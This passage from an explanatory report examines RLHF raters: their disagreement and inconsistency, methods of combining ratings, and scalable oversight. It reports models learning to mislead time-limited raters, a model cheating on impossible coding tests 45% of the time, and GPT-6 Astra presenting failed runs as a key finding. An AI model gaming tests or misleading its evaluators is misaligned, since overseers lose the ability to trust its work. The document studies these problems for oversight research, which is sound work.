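If trained colleagues differ this much, the general public will probably differ more. Most preference datasets do not record who the raters were, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider. The sample includes groups meant to match the British and American populations, plus 33 smaller national studies, but it still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

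PRISM's participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings of how important it is for a model to reflect their values averaged 54 and varied much more widely. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people seldom scored the same reply. PRISM is therefore better for studying who prefers what than for computing agreement.

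In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on the ratings of different groups. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to score replies to prompts about gender. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The paper's summary describes men as rating the replies "18% less toxic", which is a different claim. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness.

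The researchers then trained seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Training on women's ratings produced replies that scored 3.5 points lower on a 100-point toxicity scale than training on men's. The share of emotionally aware replies was 4.9 percentage points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. In each pair, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better, perhaps because harsh raters mark more replies as ones to avoid.

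"Better" here means rated better by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that scored all the results, and its scores for emotional awareness may match one group's judgments more closely than another's. The effects are also modest. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, so a developer who knows that a rater is a woman or a conservative can predict fairly little about what that rater will choose.

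### Do raters have preferences at all?

A rating is useful only if it reflects something the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often may not. Their argument draws on survey research, starting with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Later work showed that people also form opinions on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. RLHF treats all such answers as preferences. The paper concludes that developers should check whether ratings are stable before working on better ways to combine them.

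The same person sometimes gives very different scores to identical or similar items. One PRISM participant scored an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. When the same person rated two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

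Most pairs were therefore reasonably consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and reply were identical. Of these 44, they attributed 25 to people with no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to mistakes and one to a real but unsettled view. They assigned these categories largely by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to care.

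The greeting's scores might also differ because PRISM shows up to four replies at once, so the same greeting could get 100 next to poor alternatives and 50 next to good ones. People who use a slider erratically may still choose consistently between two answers, which is what raters usually do in RLHF. The evidence that people score erratically is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lack preferences.

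Rater inconsistency did not average out in PluriHarms. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, and removing the least consistent changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The gap in scores could be partly a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering for consistency would mostly keep strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves the trained model.

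They also consider the objection that the raters weren't paying attention, and reply that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency, so a vendor cannot avoid the problem by hiring different people. They answer the complaint that repeated ratings cost too much by saying that a small subset is enough to be useful. That seems right, even if one rejects the broader argument.

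### What a single reward hides

Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and seven choose A. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 70% preference into a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether each rater would pick A seven times out of ten, or seven raters would always pick A and three would always pick B.

Agreement statistics can't distinguish the two situations either, because two raters picked at random from a large group of waverers or of firm raters agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Having the same raters repeat the comparison does distinguish them, since firm raters always make the same choice again and waverers do so only 58% of the time.

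A model trained only to maximize the reward gives everyone A. People who waver between the two answers lose little, but those who firmly prefer B get the wrong answer every time. In practice, training also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, which leaves some chance of B. Under the solution that Liu and colleagues derive, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between A and B, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the odds start out even, a β of 1 gives A and B in the ratio 7 to 3, while a β of 0.1 gives about 4,800 to 1. Engineers usually choose β to keep training stable, but it also determines how often the minority's answer appears. Even at 7 to 3, the model gives B at random rather than to the people who want it.

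Forced choices also hide cases where raters would accept both answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one reply. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence can reasonably be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The 79% is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would produce about 80%. It does show that picking one winner discards replies that most raters accepted.

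### Ways of combining ratings

Every method of combining ratings makes an assumption about why raters disagree.

| Method | What it assumes | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One answer is better, and most raters can tell | A firm minority wants something else, or too few people rate each item |
| Keeping or averaging all ratings | Every rating carries some information | Raters want opposite things and the middle suits nobody |
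| Weighting by estimated reliability | There is one true preference, and departures from it are errors | The dissenters have different values, or know better |
| Separate rewards for groups | Members of a group want similar things | The group is divided, or the user's group is unknown |
| Predicting the spread of ratings | The spread itself is worth keeping | The developer reduces it to an average before using it |

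Ali and colleagues compared several simple methods for handling disagreement. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging lowered it by 0.229, and majority vote by 0.158. Using only the items on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. Part of the gap between keeping every rating and requiring full agreement reflects the amount of data, since keeping every rating gives many more training examples. But averaging did much better than majority vote, even though both give one label per item. With about three raters per item and five possible scores, ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random. That probably explains why majority vote barely beat picking one rater's score, which lowered toxicity by 0.146.

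Weighting ratings by reliability is attractive when the main problem is carelessness. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate the true preference for each comparison and each rater's accuracy together, using each estimate to update the other until both stop changing. They then give more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. The method usually improved results on automated tests. One model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, though another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

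The method cannot tell a legitimate minority from unreliable raters. If the three raters who favor B in the earlier example dissent in the same way on many items, the method will score them as unreliable. It may even count their votes for B as evidence for A, because those votes tend to occur on items where it infers a "true" preference for A. A test that reports only an average win rate would not reveal the harm to users who share these raters' view. Before using such weights, a developer should check whether the low-scoring raters fail items with known answers or contradict themselves on repeated ones. If they do neither, they are probably not careless.

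Separate rewards for each group avoid treating a minority's view as error, but the developer must choose the groups. The low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests that gender, politics and ethnicity are crude ways to group raters. Liu and colleagues describe models that instead estimate a reward for each individual, but these need enough ratings from each person and some information about the user who will receive the answer.

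*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a probability for each possible score rather than a single number. Its prediction can have two peaks, one for people who love an answer and one for people who hate it. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. But accuracy at picking the preferred answer does not show that the peaks match real groups of people, and the spread of scores alone can't distinguish ten raters who are each unsure from two groups who firmly disagree.

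When careful raters still disagree about an answer, Jafari and colleagues suggest treating the disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behavior. They also recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general chatbot can't know whether the next message will come from someone in danger or someone who is just curious, so the developer has to choose a default and should disclose whose approach it follows.

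## Checking whether the raters can judge the answers

Raters can follow the instructions, agree with each other and still all miss the same mistake, so a buyer also needs to know how often they notice wrong answers. Mistakes get harder to notice as models improve, and a model that outperforms its raters may make some that none of them can find.

### The argument about superhuman answers

A reward model learns to predict what raters approve of, and their approval tracks quality only where they can detect mistakes. If a rater can't tell that one of two answers contains a mistake, they choose based on something else, such as how clear or confident the answers sound, and the reward model learns to reward that. Training then removes the mistakes that raters notice, because those lower the reward, and leaves the ones they miss. A model that is better than its raters at a task will still make some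 mistakes, and the raters will miss more and more of them.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and raters approve 90% of the correct ones. The table shows how the set of approved answers changes as mistakes become harder to catch.

| Wrong answers out of 100 | Share of wrong answers caught | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Wrong share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
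| 30 | 80% | 63 | 6 | 8.7% |
| 30 | 40% | 63 | 18 | 22.2% |
| 15 | 10% | 76.5 | 13.5 | 15.0% |

When the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, raters approve 81 answers instead of 69, even though the model is no better. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think it had improved. If the model does improve, giving 15 wrong answers instead of 30, but raters catch only 40% of them, someone who relies on approved answers still gets more wrong ones than with the original model and raters who catch 80%.

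The argument supports the conclusion that ratings alone are not enough to train or test such a model, but not the much stronger conclusion that people cannot supervise it at all. That would also require that nothing can help raters see what they missed. People can often recognize a mistake once someone points it out, even if they would not have found it themselves, and a computer can check some answers without them. A model that beats its raters on average can also still make mistakes that any of them would notice.

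### An experiment with raters short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In their reading task, a small language model answered a question about a text of about 5,000 tokens (close to 4,000 words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

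The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one built from general chat preferences. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to build a reward model. Raters in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

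Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. Ten university students with Python experience judged the programs. Raters had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program. They earned more when they were right, and they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
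|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely increased. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, raters judged their answers less accurately than chance. The raters put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on answers to reading questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on programs after it. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and the models misled raters much less.

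Reading 4,000 words usually takes about a quarter of an hour, so under the time limits, the raters who read the text could only skim it for passages that seemed to support the argument. Many paid raters probably work this way, but we can learn little from the result about what a careful reader would catch. The study did not vary the raters' skill or time, and it had them judge one answer at a time. In a preference comparison, a better answer might expose a mistake in the other.

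Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and found a more serious problem, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut each reading text to roughly its first 480 tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text contained too little information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given any of the text. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training rewarded it for answers that sounded right. The program had also cut off roughly a third of the coding problems.

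Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer language model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic, because human raters often have limited information too, but their paper did not mention that text was missing.

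Both results fit the argument, since the model made persuasive mistakes when its reward could not depend on the truth and gave more correct answers when the reward model had access to the evidence. But the original experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes answers harder to judge. The check does not show the opposite either, because it covered only one of the three setups. It also used no human raters, so nobody knows whether people would have caught the mistakes in the 28% of answers that the retrained model still got wrong.

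### What experts noticed in 2026

Raters can also reject answers that are right. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, but its score was lower at first because several of its answers did not match the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked their work, they found subtle mistakes in it, and in each case the model had been right. Training on the first grades would have penalized these correct answers.

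The specialists could settle these cases because each problem had a definite answer, usually a number, and a mismatch prompted them to look again. In ordinary rating, nothing contradicts the rater's verdict, so nobody rechecks it. The study also suggests that mistakes become harder to spot as models improve. Weaker models made some mistakes that an expert would find obvious, such as applying five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem, while Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler ones. Even so, the specialists eventually recognized that Astra was right, so the strong conclusion does not follow from this case.

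Epoch AI's tests of its own work are more encouraging for human raters. The group gave models tasks that its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard for employees.

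*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that graders caught in an earlier round, when the best models met 65% of the rubric. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who runs such experiments would spot the error quickly, but a generalist who read only the write-up might well accept the finding.

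The 65% figure could be too high if the graders missed faults, or too low if some of their objections were mistaken, as the physicists' were. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones that need judgment. Human graders therefore seem to keep their advantage mainly on open-ended tasks, where it is hardest to prove that they are right.

### Domain experts

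The most obvious solution is to hire raters who know the subject, and developers already do this. Experts should catch more mistakes, but their knowledge has to match the task closely. Chandra and colleagues point out that a specialist in one of their problem areas would probably not know the terminology of another. Rating answers in advanced physics therefore requires a more specific qualification than being a physicist.

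Expert time is also scarce. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. If each prompt took an expert a day, one person would need more than 130 years to do them all. Checking an answer is often quicker than working it out, but a reviewer who doesn't redo the calculation may miss the kind of slip the physicists made in their own solutions.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think AI could produce more work than reviewers can check long before that work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of work and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without help from AI. If they can't, development of that piece stops until they can.

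A buyer could use this method by asking raters to explain a sample of their verdicts. This would expose raters who approve work they do not understand, though an expert can give a good explanation and still be wrong. Hiring experts also does not help when the work is too hard for even the best of them, or when they legitimately disagree, as the psychiatrists did about mental health replies.

### AI critics

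An AI critic reads an answer and lists possible faults for the rater to check. OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early example from 2024, reviewed code written by ChatGPT. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these false bugs than it did alone.

False reports can lead raters to reject good answers. In the earlier example with 30 wrong answers, a critic might raise the share of wrong answers that raters catch from 40% to 80% but lower their approval of correct answers from 90% to 70%. The share of approved answers that are wrong would then fall from 22.2% to 10.9%, while the number of correct answers they reject would rise from 7 to 21. Whether that is a good trade depends on the product. A developer of medical software might accept it, but one training a model to solve new problems could end up penalizing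 the most original answers.

Newer results suggest that AI judges also need checking. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google warns that they tend to favor longer answers, may change their verdict when the options change order, and can miss incorrect or unsafe answers. They may also give higher scores to models related to them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for freelance projects that opens the finished files and inspects them as a client would, but the center concludes that human judges are still necessary.

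High agreement among AI judges does not show that they can judge the answers. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had two people, one of them a professional, and five models judge what later astronomy papers had done with a set of research questions. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17, while the leading models agreed with each other at 0.60. Each model's agreement with the professional was only 0.17 to 0.26. Mao attributes the low agreement to the categories rather than the judges, and notes that the models' agreement with each other would have made the labels look about three times as reliable as they were.

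A critic is most useful when it points to something the rater can verify, such as a line of code that fails on a particular input. It is much less useful when the rater can't check its claims, or when it tends to miss the same errors as the model, which is more likely if both come from the same company. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such aids on subtle, misleading mistakes, which matter most here.

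### Debate and smaller tasks

Critics are one kind of scalable oversight, a term for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. In debate, another method, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that the model defending the wrong answer will have to rely on a false step, and that its opponent will point it out. The judge would then need to check only that step. Other methods break a large job into parts, have people judge each part, and combine their judgments.

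Early results for debate were mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab using such methods in production.

Splitting the job into smaller parts helps only if people judge the parts more accurately than they would judge the whole. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute point out that some of the parts will still be hard judgment calls, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

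The other obstacle is combining verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole. A debate reduces a claim to a chain of deductions, so one false step is enough to reject the argument. Much real evidence does not work like this, because separate pieces can share a flaw. Suppose ten experiments each have an even chance of missing a fault in a model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If they all rest on the same assumption and fail together, the chance is 1 in 2. So raters could judge each experiment correctly and still be badly wrong about the model.

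### Tests and formal proofs

Where a computer can check an answer, a developer may not need raters. The best examples come from mathematics, where AI agents have solved major open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. OpenAI published that solution with a formal proof, which a program can check step by step. This is the clearest counterexample to the strong conclusion, because people who trust the checker can rely on work far beyond their own ability. They still have to make sure that the formal statement describes the problem they wanted solved.

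Software tests give a weaker guarantee, since they cover only the cases someone thought to include. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass the two easiest tests without becoming much more accurate, but its accuracy improved when they rewarded it for passing all the tests. A model may also try to pass a test without doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on tests 45% of the time when the coding task was impossible. Someone should therefore check a sample of passing answers as well as the failures.

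Tests and proofs don't cover most of what people hire professionals to do. No program can determine whether a legal memo serves the client or a reply will comfort someone in distress. Even in physics, a calculation with a checkable answer usually comes late in the work, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck, though they cannot quantify this and acknowledge that other physicists may disagree.

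### Research that resists checking

Some work is hard to check with any of these methods. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success, and they worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding, from a large body of experiments, whether the next AI model is safe to release. Developers increasingly use AI for this research, and the researchers argue that this could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

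Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes might be harder to find. Training an AI on human approval concentrates its mistakes where reviewers don't look, some will not resemble human mistakes, and some of its arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow. Scientists usually correct their errors eventually. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory. But a developer that wrongly judges a model safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

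The paper argues mostly from principle and treats how far breaking up the work would help as an open question. It suggests testing each aid on tasks that are hard for a non-expert to judge but easy for a specialist, whose verdict can serve as the correct answer. A buyer can do this on a small scale by having specialists with plenty of time establish which of a few hundred answers are wrong. The ordinary raters then judge the same answers under their usual time limit, with and without the aid. The answers should come from the model after training, because planted mistakes may be easier to catch than those that remain after training.

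The buyer can use the test to measure the share of wrong answers the raters catch and the share of correct answers they approve, the two numbers needed for the approval example. The test works only if the specialists can tell which answers are wrong. If they can't, the buyer can still count how many answers the raters approve, but not how many of those are wrong.
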